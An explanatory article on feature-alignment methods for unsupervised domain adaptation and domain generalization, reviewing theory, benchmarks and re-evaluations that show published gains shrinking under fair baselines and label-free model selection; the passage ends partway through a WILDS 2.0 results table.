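# How well feature alignment methods work on realistic distribution shifts and with pretrained models

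## What feature alignment is and how it is tested

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. For example, a classifier may be trained on one hospital's tissue slides and used on another's, or trained on computer renderings and used to sort real photographs. Accuracy usually drops. Feature alignment is one family of methods for reducing this drop. It adds a term to the training loss that makes the network's internal features statistically similar on the old and new data, in the hope that a classifier that works on the old data will then work on the new. The best-known methods date from the mid-2010s and produced large gains on the benchmarks of the time. It is much less clear whether they still improve much on a well-trained ordinary classifier when the shifts are ones that people meet in practice and the networks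 are modern pretrained ones.

### The setting

Suppose someone has thousands of labelled photographs of clocks and butterflies and wants to classify sketches of the same things. They also have many sketches, but none are labelled. The photographs come from the source domain, which is the distribution with labels, and the sketches come from the target domain, which is the distribution the model will be used on.

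The simplest method is to ignore the sketches and train only on the photographs. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or source-only training, and it picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ over the labelled source examples. All other methods are compared against ERM.

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) also uses the sketches, but without labels. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) defines it as learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, with the goal of doing well on the target. In domain generalization, which is a harder problem, the learner has several labelled source domains, such as photographs, paintings and clipart, but sees no sketches before the test. The same alignment methods are used in both settings, since they can align source domains with each other when there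 is no target data. Results from domain generalization are only indirect evidence about UDA, because UDA methods see unlabelled data from the test distribution during training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$, where $\phi$ turns an image into a vector of numbers (the features) and $w$ turns the features into a class. The backbone is the pretrained network that supplies $\phi$. For years the usual choice was ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Newer work uses transformers such as Swin, or the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text from the internet. Practitioners then fine-tune the backbone on the source data while applying alignment to the features.

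### Two ways to align

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It adds a second classifier $D$, the discriminator, which looks at the features of an image and predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. The training objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{source}}(\phi, w)\;-\;\lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(\phi, D).$$

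The first term is the ordinary classification loss on labelled photographs. The second is the discriminator's loss on both photographs and sketches, which needs no class labels. Because of the minus sign, maximizing over $D$ makes the discriminator as accurate as possible, while minimizing over $\phi$ pushes the features towards a point where no discriminator does better than chance. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and with $\lambda = 0$ the objective reduces to ERM.

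The implementation is short. Ganin and colleagues place a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the discriminator. It passes the features through unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so standard training code handles the whole contest in one step. After training, the discriminator has no further use. (The word "adversarial" refers only to this contest between two parts of a network. It has nothing to do with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes.)

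A toy experiment with DANN shows the intended effect. The source was 300 labelled points in two interlocking half-moons, and the target was a similar set without labels, rotated by 35 degrees. A plain network with 15 hidden units classified the source well but misclassified part of the target. DANN, with the same architecture, classified both sets perfectly.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) needs no discriminator. In the deep-network version that Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, introduced, the extra loss is

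$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. The squared Frobenius norm is just the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. A covariance matrix records which features tend to rise and fall together, and Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, explain the idea with Western films: in a target domain where most people wear hats, the "head" feature goes with the "hat" feature, and the source features should pick up that correlation. Their earlier linear version did this in two steps, first removing the correlations from the source features and then imposing those of the target. Some later implementations, including the one in the WILDS benchmark, penalize differences between the feature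 means as well.

CORAL is easier to optimize than DANN but less sensitive to differences between distributions, since two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in ways that a discriminator would detect. Neither loss is useful alone. Sun and Saenko point out that a network that maps every image to a single point has a CORAL loss of zero but cannot classify anything. They therefore add the CORAL loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss, as in DANN.

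Four later methods appear often in the comparisons:

- CDAN (some papers write CDANN) gives the discriminator the class predictions together with the features, so that it compares clocks with clocks and not just photographs with sketches.
- MCD, from *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), trains two classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images and trains the features to make them agree.
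- MDD (margin disparity discrepancy) trains an auxiliary classifier to agree with the main one on the source and disagree with it on the target, and trains the features to shrink that difference.
- MCC (minimum class confusion) has no discriminator and instead penalizes target predictions that split their probability between classes.

### The argument for alignment, and the hole in it

The theoretical case rests on a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. In the form that *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates, it holds for every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$, with two classes:

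$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)\;+\;d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\;+\;\beta.$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_S$ are the error rates on target and source. The divergence in the middle works as follows. Take any two classifiers from the family and ask how often they disagree on photographs and how often on sketches; the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. The last term, $\beta = \inf_{h'}[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')]$, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can reach. (Many papers put a factor of ½ before the divergence, because they define it with a factor of 2.)

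Nobody can compute the divergence exactly for a deep network, but a discriminator trained to tell the domains apart gives an estimate. If the best discriminator one can train has error $\varepsilon$, the usual proxy for the distance is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. This is 2 when the discriminator separates the domains perfectly and 0 when it guesses. DANN therefore trains a discriminator to estimate a divergence of this kind and trains its features to reduce it.

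Alignment lowers the divergence term in the bound. Ordinary supervised training lowers the source error, as it does in ERM. Nothing in the DANN or CORAL objective lowers $\beta$, and measuring it would require target labels, which these methods don't have. "Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" notes that the bound guarantees a low target error only when $\beta$ is low.

For fixed features, $\beta$ depends only on the family of classifiers, not on which classifier is chosen. But alignment changes the features, which can change $\beta$. Suppose the network gives clock photographs the same features as butterfly sketches, and butterfly photographs the same features as clock sketches, with equal numbers of each. The discriminator is then at chance, so the divergence is zero. The source error can also be zero, but then every sketch gets the wrong label. No classifier on these features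 can bring the sum of the source and target errors below 1. The bound still holds, but it is useless because it allows a target error of 1.

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, call it a well-known drawback that DANN with an expressive feature extractor can pair source and target examples arbitrarily. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, acknowledge that their alignment method assumes that matching the inputs will also match the labels, which may not happen. They offer a second version, built on the MCD procedure, to reduce the risk. When class proportions differ between the domains, perfect alignment forces some error on at least one of them. The theory therefore gives a reason to try alignment, but experiments are needed to show whether it matches the features correctly.

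### The benchmarks

Office-Home, one of the smaller test sets, has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories and four domains: art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Some categories have as few as 15 images in the art domain. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced the dataset in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

VisDA-2017 tests adaptation from synthetic to real images in 12 classes. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, rendered 152,397 source images from 1,907 three-dimensional models. They supplied two real target domains, one for tuning, with 55,388 objects cropped from the COCO photo collection, and one for the final test, with 72,372 objects cropped from YouTube frames. They separated the two because researchers kept tuning on test-domain labels, which a real user would not have. The shift is severe.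 AlexNet, an early convolutional network, reached 28% on the COCO images after training on renderings and 87% after training on labelled COCO images. Later papers differ in which target domain they use. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on the Predictive Uncertainty of Models* (2022) uses the COCO images, while *Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Calibration for Active Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses the 72,372 YouTube images, so two "VisDA" scores may refer to different images.

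DomainNet is much larger, with 345 classes in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. Peng and colleagues built it for their 2018 moment-matching paper by searching the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting" and paying 20 annotators for about 2,500 hours of filtering. The per-domain counts in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) add up to 586,575 images, though a table in the 2018 paper gives 569,010. The photo-and-sketch example above is one of DomainNet's 30 source-target pairs.

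Many studies that report results on DomainNet use only part of it. *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Tan, Peng and Saenko, 2019) kept 40 classes and four domains because some of the others contained many mislabelled images. *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy* (2019) kept 126 classes and four domains for a similar reason. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports a single pair, clipart to sketch, for lack of computing power. Accuracies on these different subsets are not comparable, and even accuracies on the same subset may not be. Tan and colleagues got 62.5% from source-only training of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, averaged over 12 pairs. Shen and colleagues got 26.7% with the same number of classes, domains and pairs, but without ImageNet pretraining, which they left out so that every method would learn from the same data. The lack of pretraining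 probably explains most of the gap. The effect of alignment can therefore be judged only from differences within one study, under one set of conditions.

All three benchmarks use changes in visual style that were chosen for testing. WILDS instead collects shifts that arise in real-world use. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, which made it possible to test UDA methods on them.

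| WILDS dataset | Task | Domains | Labelled examples | Unlabelled data in the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Species in a camera-trap photo | 323 cameras | 203,029 | Other cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | Target hospital | Average accuracy |
| FMoW | Land use from a satellite image | 16 years × 5 regions | 141,696 | Target years | Accuracy in the worst region |
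| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from a satellite image | 23 countries, urban and rural | 19,669 | Target countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in a field photo | 47 imaging sessions | 6,515 | Target sessions | Average accuracy over domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of a molecule | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 437,929 | Target scaffolds | Average precision |
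| CivilComments | Toxicity of an online comment | 16 demographic groups | 448,000 | Extra comments | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | 3,920 reviewers | 539,502 | Target reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, which count both misses and false alarms, so rare animals weigh as much as common ones. The unlabelled data in iWildCam2020 and CivilComments do not come from the target domains, so those two fall outside UDA in the strict sense. Several of the scores are also based on the group where the model does worst rather than on the average, unlike those in the older benchmarks.

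### What makes a baseline strong

An alignment method's reported gain is its score minus the score of a baseline trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), so a weak baseline makes the gain larger without the method being any better. A fair baseline uses the same training setup as the alignment run, without the alignment loss.

Augmentation is the easiest part of a comparison between alignment methods and ERM to get wrong. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each image, with crops, flips and colour changes, and some of these alterations resemble the distribution shift. For example, hospitals stain tissue differently, and random colour changes cover part of that difference. With augmentation alone, Sagawa and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%, and Shen and colleagues raised it on the 40-class DomainNet from 26.7% to 37.7%. If an alignment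 method is trained with strong augmentation and ERM is not, these gains of about 11 points will be wrongly attributed to alignment.

Methods being compared also need the same backbone with the same pretraining, because accuracy before adaptation varies widely between models. On the YouTube half of VisDA, AlexNet trained only on renderings scored 31%, while three entrants in the 2017 challenge used their own models, which scored between 45% and 64% before any adaptation.

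Alignment methods have extra settings to tune, above all $\lambda$, which creates more chances of finding a lucky run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm, including ERM, a random search of 20 trials per test domain, with a ResNet-50 and the same augmentation on all the photographic datasets. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Repetition matters because results can vary widely across random seeds. On Camelyon17, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM runs with augmentation had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across seeds, so a single run that wins by three or four points there is not evidence that a method is better.

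The last condition is the rule for choosing among the trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules: validating on held-out data from the source domains, validating on each source domain in turn while training on the others, and validating on labelled target data. They call the third "oracle" selection and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, since a real user has no target labels. They also warn against comparing a method selected this way with a baseline that was not. WILDS supplies labelled validation data that differ from both the training and the test distribution. Choosing $\lambda$ with only source labels is a hard problem in its own right, and if a paper does not report how $\lambda$ was chosen, readers cannot tell whether anyone else could get the same gain.

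## Published gains and what re-runs under equal conditions left of them

In the first results on VisDA-2017, alignment raised scores by 14.5 to 23.5 percentage points. Peng and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, training AlexNet on the renderings with the alignment loss of either Deep CORAL or DAN (deep adaptation network). DAN penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another measure of the distance between two sets of features. On the COCO photographs, source-only training scored 28.1%, Deep CORAL 45.5% and DAN 51.6%. On the YouTube frames, the three scores were 30.8%, 45.3% and 49.8%.

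These are averages over the 12 classes, and the baseline was very weak on some of them. On COCO, the source-only network recognised fewer than 4% of the bicycles, people and trucks. DAN raised bicycles to 47% and people to 36%, but lowered cars from 52% to 32%. In the 2017 challenge, the winning team went from 45.3% before adaptation to 92.8% after it, less than a point below a large network trained on labelled YouTube frames. The next two teams went from about 64% to 88% and 85%. Since the teams used different networks as well as different methods, their scores don't show how much alignment contributed.

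Later work used ResNets. In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CDAN and MCC on VisDA with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101. They tried five settings of one hyperparameter for each method and scored checkpoints throughout training. Accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 74.1% for CDAN and from 67.1% to 74.5% for MCC, so the two methods were about equal at their best and differed mainly in how much a bad choice of settings lowered accuracy. The VisDA comparison doesn't show how much alignment helped, because it has no source-only baseline, but CDAN's 23-point range is about as large as the whole gain that DAN had shown over AlexNet.

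VisDA has a separate target domain for this kind of tuning, but *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) reports that the vast majority of UDA research has not tuned that way. A leading score on VisDA may therefore depend a good deal on selection that a real user could not do.

### DomainBed: alignment against a tuned baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the first large comparison of domain generalization methods under equal conditions. The first release of their testbed, DomainBed, had seven datasets and nine algorithms, including DANN, CORAL, an MMD method and a class-conditional version of DANN. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. The table gives accuracy (%) under each of the three selection rules.

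| How they chose the model | Average over | ERM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source data | All seven datasets | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| | DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.8 | 38.4 |
| Leaving out one source domain at a time | All seven datasets | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| | DomainNet | 40.8 | 41.9 | 37.5 |
| Target labels (oracle) | All seven datasets | 68.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| | DomainNet | 41.6 | 42.1 | 38.3 |

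CORAL beat ERM by 0.1 or 0.2 points on average under every rule. DANN lost to ERM under every rule, including by about three points on DomainNet, far more than the standard errors of 0.2 or less. None of the other algorithms improved on ERM's average by more than one point. Some gains on single datasets were larger. With held-out source data, DANN beat ERM by 1.2 points on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, and CORAL did so by 1.1 points on Office-Home.

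More surprisingly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM beat the best published method on all four datasets where they compared the two. On Office-Home, it scored 67.5% against a published 65.5%. They suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one digit dataset, more training data. They added that this does not refute the earlier work, because some of the older methods might benefit from the same changes. Still, at least part of the published gains must have come from poorly trained baselines.

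Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) argued in *ERM++* that even DomainBed's ERM was undertuned. They changed how it was trained, without using domain labels in the loss. Instead of stopping after a fixed, fairly small number of steps, they trained until accuracy on held-out source data stopped improving, then retrained on all the source data, including the held-out part. They also started from ResNet-50 weights pretrained with stronger augmentation, trained the new classification layer alone for a few hundred steps before updating the backbone, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

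On the five non-digit DomainBed datasets, the older ERM averaged 64.2%, CORAL 64.5%, DANN 62.6% and ERM++ 68.9%. On DomainNet the scores were 44.0%, 41.5%, 38.3% and 50.8%. Removing weight averaging lowered ERM++'s average the most, to 65.9%. Removing the better starting weights lowered it to 67.6%, so the newer pretraining explains only a small part of the improvement. The choice of starting weights can still matter a great deal. When Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 weights, the averages ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%, and the weights with the lowest average had nearly the highest accuracy on ImageNet itself.

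However, they did not train DANN or CORAL with the full ERM++ recipe, so alignment might still improve on it. The closest test in their comparison combined CORAL with SWAD, an earlier weight-averaging method. SWAD alone averaged 66.9% and SWAD with CORAL 67.3%, about the same gain as CORAL gave the weaker baseline.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, gave each method a 20-trial search on Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test. On the easy version, ERM scored 91.0%, CORAL 93.1% and DANN 94.0%. On the hard version, all three scored within a point of each other, at about 77%, with ERM slightly ahead. But they drew ERM's training batches at random and the alignment methods' batches evenly from each environment. On Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly predicts the type of bird, ERM scored 62.9%, while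 six methods with balanced batches scored between 89% and 91%, including two that do not align features. Balanced sampling therefore probably explains most of the difference on Waterbirds, and it may also explain the gain on the easy version of Spawrious.

### Re-running the UDA literature

DomainBed leaves open whether alignment helps when it can use unlabelled target data. To address this, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first surveyed 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. For every source-target pair in Office-Home and in Office-31, an older set of 31 kinds of office objects in three domains, they recorded how many points each paper's best method scored above DANN. They then averaged these gaps for each pair by year and took the largest average. On Office-31 this gap grew from 1.2 points in 2017 to 15.7 in 2021. On Office-Home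 it grew from 4.0 to 20.3, and the 2021 figure was for adapting from product pictures to art. The corresponding gap over source-only training on Office-Home was 32.5 points.

These numbers suggest that newer methods far outperform DANN, though the DANN scores in all these tables may come from a few old runs, since Musgrave and colleagues noted that authors seldom re-implement their baselines. They re-ran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 source-target pairs: six from Office-31, twelve from Office-Home, and one from MNIST digits to MNIST-M, which places the same digits on varied backgrounds. For the office datasets, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the source and started every adaptation run from that model. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm on each pair, used target labels to select the best one, and ran it four more times. They measured accuracy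 on target images that no method had seen in training.

| Method | What it adds to source training | Office-31 | Office-Home | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Nothing | 81.3 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| CORAL | Covariance alignment | 83.2 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| MCD | Two disagreeing classifiers | 84.3 | 61.9 | 94.3 |
| CDAN | Discriminator on features and predictions | 85.3 | 66.0 | 88.1 |
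| DANN | Discriminator on features | 86.7 | 65.7 | 93.8 |
| Minimum entropy | Confident target predictions | 85.8 | 66.7 | 56.4 |
| MCC | Less confusion between classes | 87.9 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| MCC with DANN | Both | 88.7 | 69.6 | 94.3 |

The re-run did not reproduce the 20-point gap over DANN. The best method beat DANN by 3.5 points from product pictures to art, and the largest gap over DANN was 7.9 points on any Office-Home pair and 5.6 points on any Office-31 pair. The best method's largest lead over source-only training on Office-Home shrank from 32.5 points to 12.7. A well-tuned DANN also matched or beat several methods published as improvements on it, including MCD on both Office datasets.

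DANN improved on source-only training by 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home. About two thirds of the Office-Home gain came from the three pairs with clipart as the target, where DANN added between 7 and 11 points. On the other nine pairs it added about 1.3 points on average, and on two of them it did slightly worse than source-only training. CORAL's average gain on Office-Home was 0.6 points, and it did worse than source-only training on five of the twelve pairs.

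On the MNIST-M digits, DANN added 36 points, while MCC added 5 and minimum entropy slightly lowered accuracy. The backgrounds change but the strokes stay the same, so it's plausible that a discriminator has little to remove except the background. On Office-Home, minimum entropy did better than DANN, even though it only penalizes unsure predictions and doesn't compare the domains. Adding DANN to MCC lowered its Office-Home score by 0.2 points and raised its Office-31 score by 0.8. Someone who already uses MCC would therefore gain little from feature alignment on object photographs, but would gain a lot on a shift like the one in MNIST-M.

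The re-run also has limits. Musgrave and colleagues used one optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule throughout, and acknowledged that some algorithms may need other settings. Their absolute scores are lower than published ones, partly because they held back a fifth of each domain. Most importantly, they gave each adaptation method 100 attempts and used target labels to choose the best, so its gain over source-only training is close to the most a user could hope for.

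Newer methods are still sensitive to training conditions. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, re-ran common algorithms and got their best Office-31 result, 91.6%, from SSRT, a transformer-based self-training method. With limited batch sizes, the same method reached 72.4% on Office-Home. Office-Home is the harder dataset, so batch size does not explain the whole difference.

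### Choosing a model without target labels

Without target labels, a user of UDA has to rely on a validator, a score they hope tracks target accuracy, to choose the weight $\lambda$, the learning rate and when to stop training. The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source data. Others also use the target images.

Information maximization (IM) looks only at the model's predictions on the target. If $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities for target image $i$, and $H$ is entropy, the score is

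$$\text{IM} = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

The first term is large when the model spreads its predictions over many classes, and the second is small when the model is confident about each image. A model that is confident but wrong also gets a high score if its predictions are spread over many classes.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) uses source labels instead. It computes the loss on each held-out source image and gives more weight to images that a separate domain classifier rates as more likely to come from the target. It adds a correction to an older method, importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV), to reduce the variance of the estimate. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can explode when the weights are nearly equal. This is a problem for feature alignment, which tries to make the two domains indistinguishable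 to a domain classifier, because the weights become nearly equal when it succeeds.

Soft neighborhood density (SND), which Saito and colleagues introduced, asks whether target images form tight groups. It takes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the model's outputs for each pair of target images and turns each row into probabilities,

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'\neq i}\exp(S_{ij'}/\tau)},$$

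with a small temperature $\tau$ of 0.05 so that distant images count for almost nothing. The score is the average entropy of the rows. High entropy means that an image has many neighbours that are about equally close, as it would in a dense cluster. The obvious weakness, which Saito and colleagues pointed out, is that a model that gives every target image the same output gets an excellent score.

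A failure seen in DANN motivated the design of SND. In one test on Office-Home, the target contained only some of the source classes, and the DANN model with the most confident target predictions was selected. That model had matched target images to the wrong source classes, and its accuracy was 35.1%. SND chose a DANN model with 70.8% accuracy. In tests where both domains had the same classes, the models SND chose were on average within about a percentage point of the best available model's accuracy.

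Musgrave and colleagues got a very different result in 2021. Without any filter, SND chose models with accuracies of 3.2% on Office-31 and 1.5% on Office-Home, the same as putting every image in one class (the datasets have 31 and 65 classes). DEV did about as badly. The two studies don't really conflict, because Saito and colleagues chose among a few values near each method's default, while Musgrave and colleagues searched widely and had many collapsed models in their pool that a validator could wrongly select. Discarding models whose source accuracy was more than 2% below the source-only model's solved the problem for DEV but not for SND. Some models evidently classified the source well and still put the whole target into one class.

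Even with this filter, choosing by IM on the four Office-Home pairs tested lost about 10 points on average compared with choosing by target labels, and choosing by DEV lost about 12. The validator had to choose the algorithm as well as its settings in these tests. With the algorithm fixed to DANN, the average loss over the 11 test pairs was 5.5 points with DEV and 9.3 with IM. DANN had gained 5.4 points over source-only training on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home, so the loss from using these validators was typically at least as large as DANN's gain.

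Most published results do not show this drop in accuracy because the models were selected using target labels. Of the 49 papers in the survey, 35 came with official code, and in 30 of those repositories the code selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Only 11 of the 35 papers named their validator, and only two of those used the same one in their code. Six papers named IWCV, DEV or reverse validation (which trains a second model on pseudo-labelled target data and checks it against the source labels). The code for five of those six used target labels, and the code for the sixth used the entropy of target predictions.

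Checkpoint selection also affects comparisons between methods. Saito and colleagues compared two adversarial alignment methods, ADVENT and AdaptSeg, on labelling each pixel of a street scene, with video-game images as the source and real photographs as the target. They scored each method by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. ADVENT beat AdaptSeg by 3.2 points when they used the best checkpoint of each, but by only 0.7 points when they chose checkpoints with SND.

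### What better validators recovered

The validators of 2021 may have been poor, and better ones might let users obtain the gains. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) tested this in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, using a million checkpoints from ten algorithms and adding 12 domain pairs from the 126-class version of DomainNet. One of the new validators, ClassAMI, clusters the features without labels, then measures how well the clusters agree with the model's predicted classes. Another uses the loss of the UDA method BNM, which rewards predictions that are both confident and varied. The third is a version of DEV with weights rescaled so that they cannot become extremely large.

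For each algorithm, they found the validator that best ranked its checkpoints. For MCC, this was ClassAMI. No validator beat accuracy on held-out source data for DANN, CDAN or MMD. The table averages their results over the pairs in each dataset.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN, target labels | DANN, best validator | MCC, target labels | MCC, best validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
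| Office-Home | 63.0 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| DomainNet (126 classes) | 50.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

When checkpoints were selected with target labels, DANN gained about seven points on DomainNet. With its best validator it gained nothing, and neither did CDAN or MMD with theirs. Source accuracy ranked most of the adapted checkpoints sensibly, but it ranked the unadapted model above all of them, so the user is left with the source-only model after a hundred training runs. MCC kept almost all of its gain on DomainNet and more than half of it on Office-Home. These figures are a little generous, since Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to find out which validator suited which algorithm.

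DANN still has this problem when the source-only model is removed from the pool. Ericsson and colleagues removed it in a comparison of six algorithms and 15 validators over 21 source-target pairs, including both target domains of VisDA. They used separate target images for adaptation, validation and testing. Choosing models by source accuracy gave DANN an average of 62.4%, against 63.5% for source-only training. The best validator overall was the V-measure, another score for the agreement between clusters and predicted classes. It gave DANN 64.6% and MCC 69.7%. The source-only baseline may be a little weak because they trained only the final layers, on top of a fixed ResNet-50.

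They also gave the baseline the same unfair help as the methods by choosing its checkpoint with target labels. This raised source-only training from 63.5% to 65.6%, while DANN chosen the same way scored 68.3%. So about two points of DANN's 4.8-point lead over the ordinary source-only model come from the selection, not the alignment. Only a quarter of all DANN checkpoints beat the ordinary source-only model, compared with 43% for MCC.

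Two of the 15 validators measure alignment itself, using the CORAL and MMD distances between source and target features. They were among the worst, selecting models that averaged 56.3% and 51.6%, far below source-only training. Similarity between domains in feature space is apparently poor evidence that their classes match, as the theory implied.

A user could label a few target images and use them to tune an alignment method. Saito and colleagues considered this reasonable for methods that no validator can tune, as long as papers disclose it. But Musgrave and colleagues objected in 2021 that anyone with labelled target images should also train on them, since some labelled target data is better than none. The problem is then no longer unsupervised, and alignment should be compared with methods that learn directly from those labels.

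## WILDS: alignment on real changes of hospital, region and camera

WILDS supplies labelled validation data from a source other than the training and target data, so researchers can choose settings and stopping points without target labels or the unreliable validators that UDA users otherwise depend on. Such labels may be available in practice even when target labels are not. For example, a team could train a tumour detector on slides from three hospitals and tune it on labelled slides from a fourth before using it in a fifth.

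### The first release: CORAL without target data

The first version of WILDS had no unlabelled data, so Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (*WILDS*, 2020) used CORAL for domain generalization. They treated each training hospital or camera as its own domain and aligned these domains with each other.

Models trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) did much worse under these shifts. On Camelyon17, ERM classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of patches from the test hospital. On iWildCam2020, its macro F1 was 47.0 on known cameras and 31.0 on new ones. The difficulty of the test hospital's slides alone doesn't explain the Camelyon17 drop, because when Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

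CORAL recovered little of the loss. It scored 32.8 on iWildCam2020, against 31.0 for ERM, and 31.7 on FMoW, against 32.3. On Camelyon17 it scored 59.5%, almost 11 points below ERM. Its one large gain was on the online comments of CivilComments, where accuracy in the worst group rose from 56.0% to 65.6%. But Koh and colleagues attributed this gain to their implementation, which drew extra examples from minority groups. In the second release, ERM with class-balanced batches scored 66.6% on the same test without any alignment.

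On Camelyon17, CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM on the validation hospital (86.2% against 84.9%), and it also scored higher on held-out patches from the training hospitals. Anyone choosing between the two methods on these results would have picked CORAL and lost 11 points of accuracy on the test hospital. The tuning procedure had already chosen the smallest CORAL penalty available, so an overly strong penalty is not an obvious explanation for the loss.

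Part of the difficulty is the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its patches looked the most distinct. Accuracy varied far more between random seeds there than at the validation hospital, so the WILDS standard for Camelyon17 is ten seeds instead of the usual three. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) also reports that performance on the training distribution is negatively correlated with performance outside it on Camelyon17, but positively correlated on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Choosing a model by its accuracy on source data may therefore work well for changes of artistic style but badly for changes of hospital.

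### The second release: alignment with target data

The 14.5 million unlabelled examples in WILDS 2.0 let CORAL and DANN compare the training data with data from the place of use, as they were designed to. Sagawa and colleagues ran more than 600 experiments. For each method and dataset, they tried ten random settings, picked the best on the labelled validation data, and reran it with three to ten random seeds. For CORAL and DANN, they drew the weight $\lambda$ from the range 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale. They also tuned the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples.

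All methods, including ERM, used the same augmentation on the image classification and regression datasets. For classification, this was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. PovertyMap's satellite images have more than three colour channels, so they needed a slightly different set of operations. The text and molecule datasets had no augmentation. Methods that used unlabelled data also had roughly twice the computation of ERM, so any unfairness in the comparison probably put ERM at a disadvantage.

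Sagawa and colleagues tested CORAL and DANN on six of the eight datasets. They left out GlobalWheat because the methods are not easy to apply to drawing boxes around wheat heads, and CivilComments because its labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same distribution, so there is nothing to align. The table gives average scores on the test domains, with standard deviations across repeated runs in parentheses.

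| Dataset | Score | ERM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy (%) | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) |
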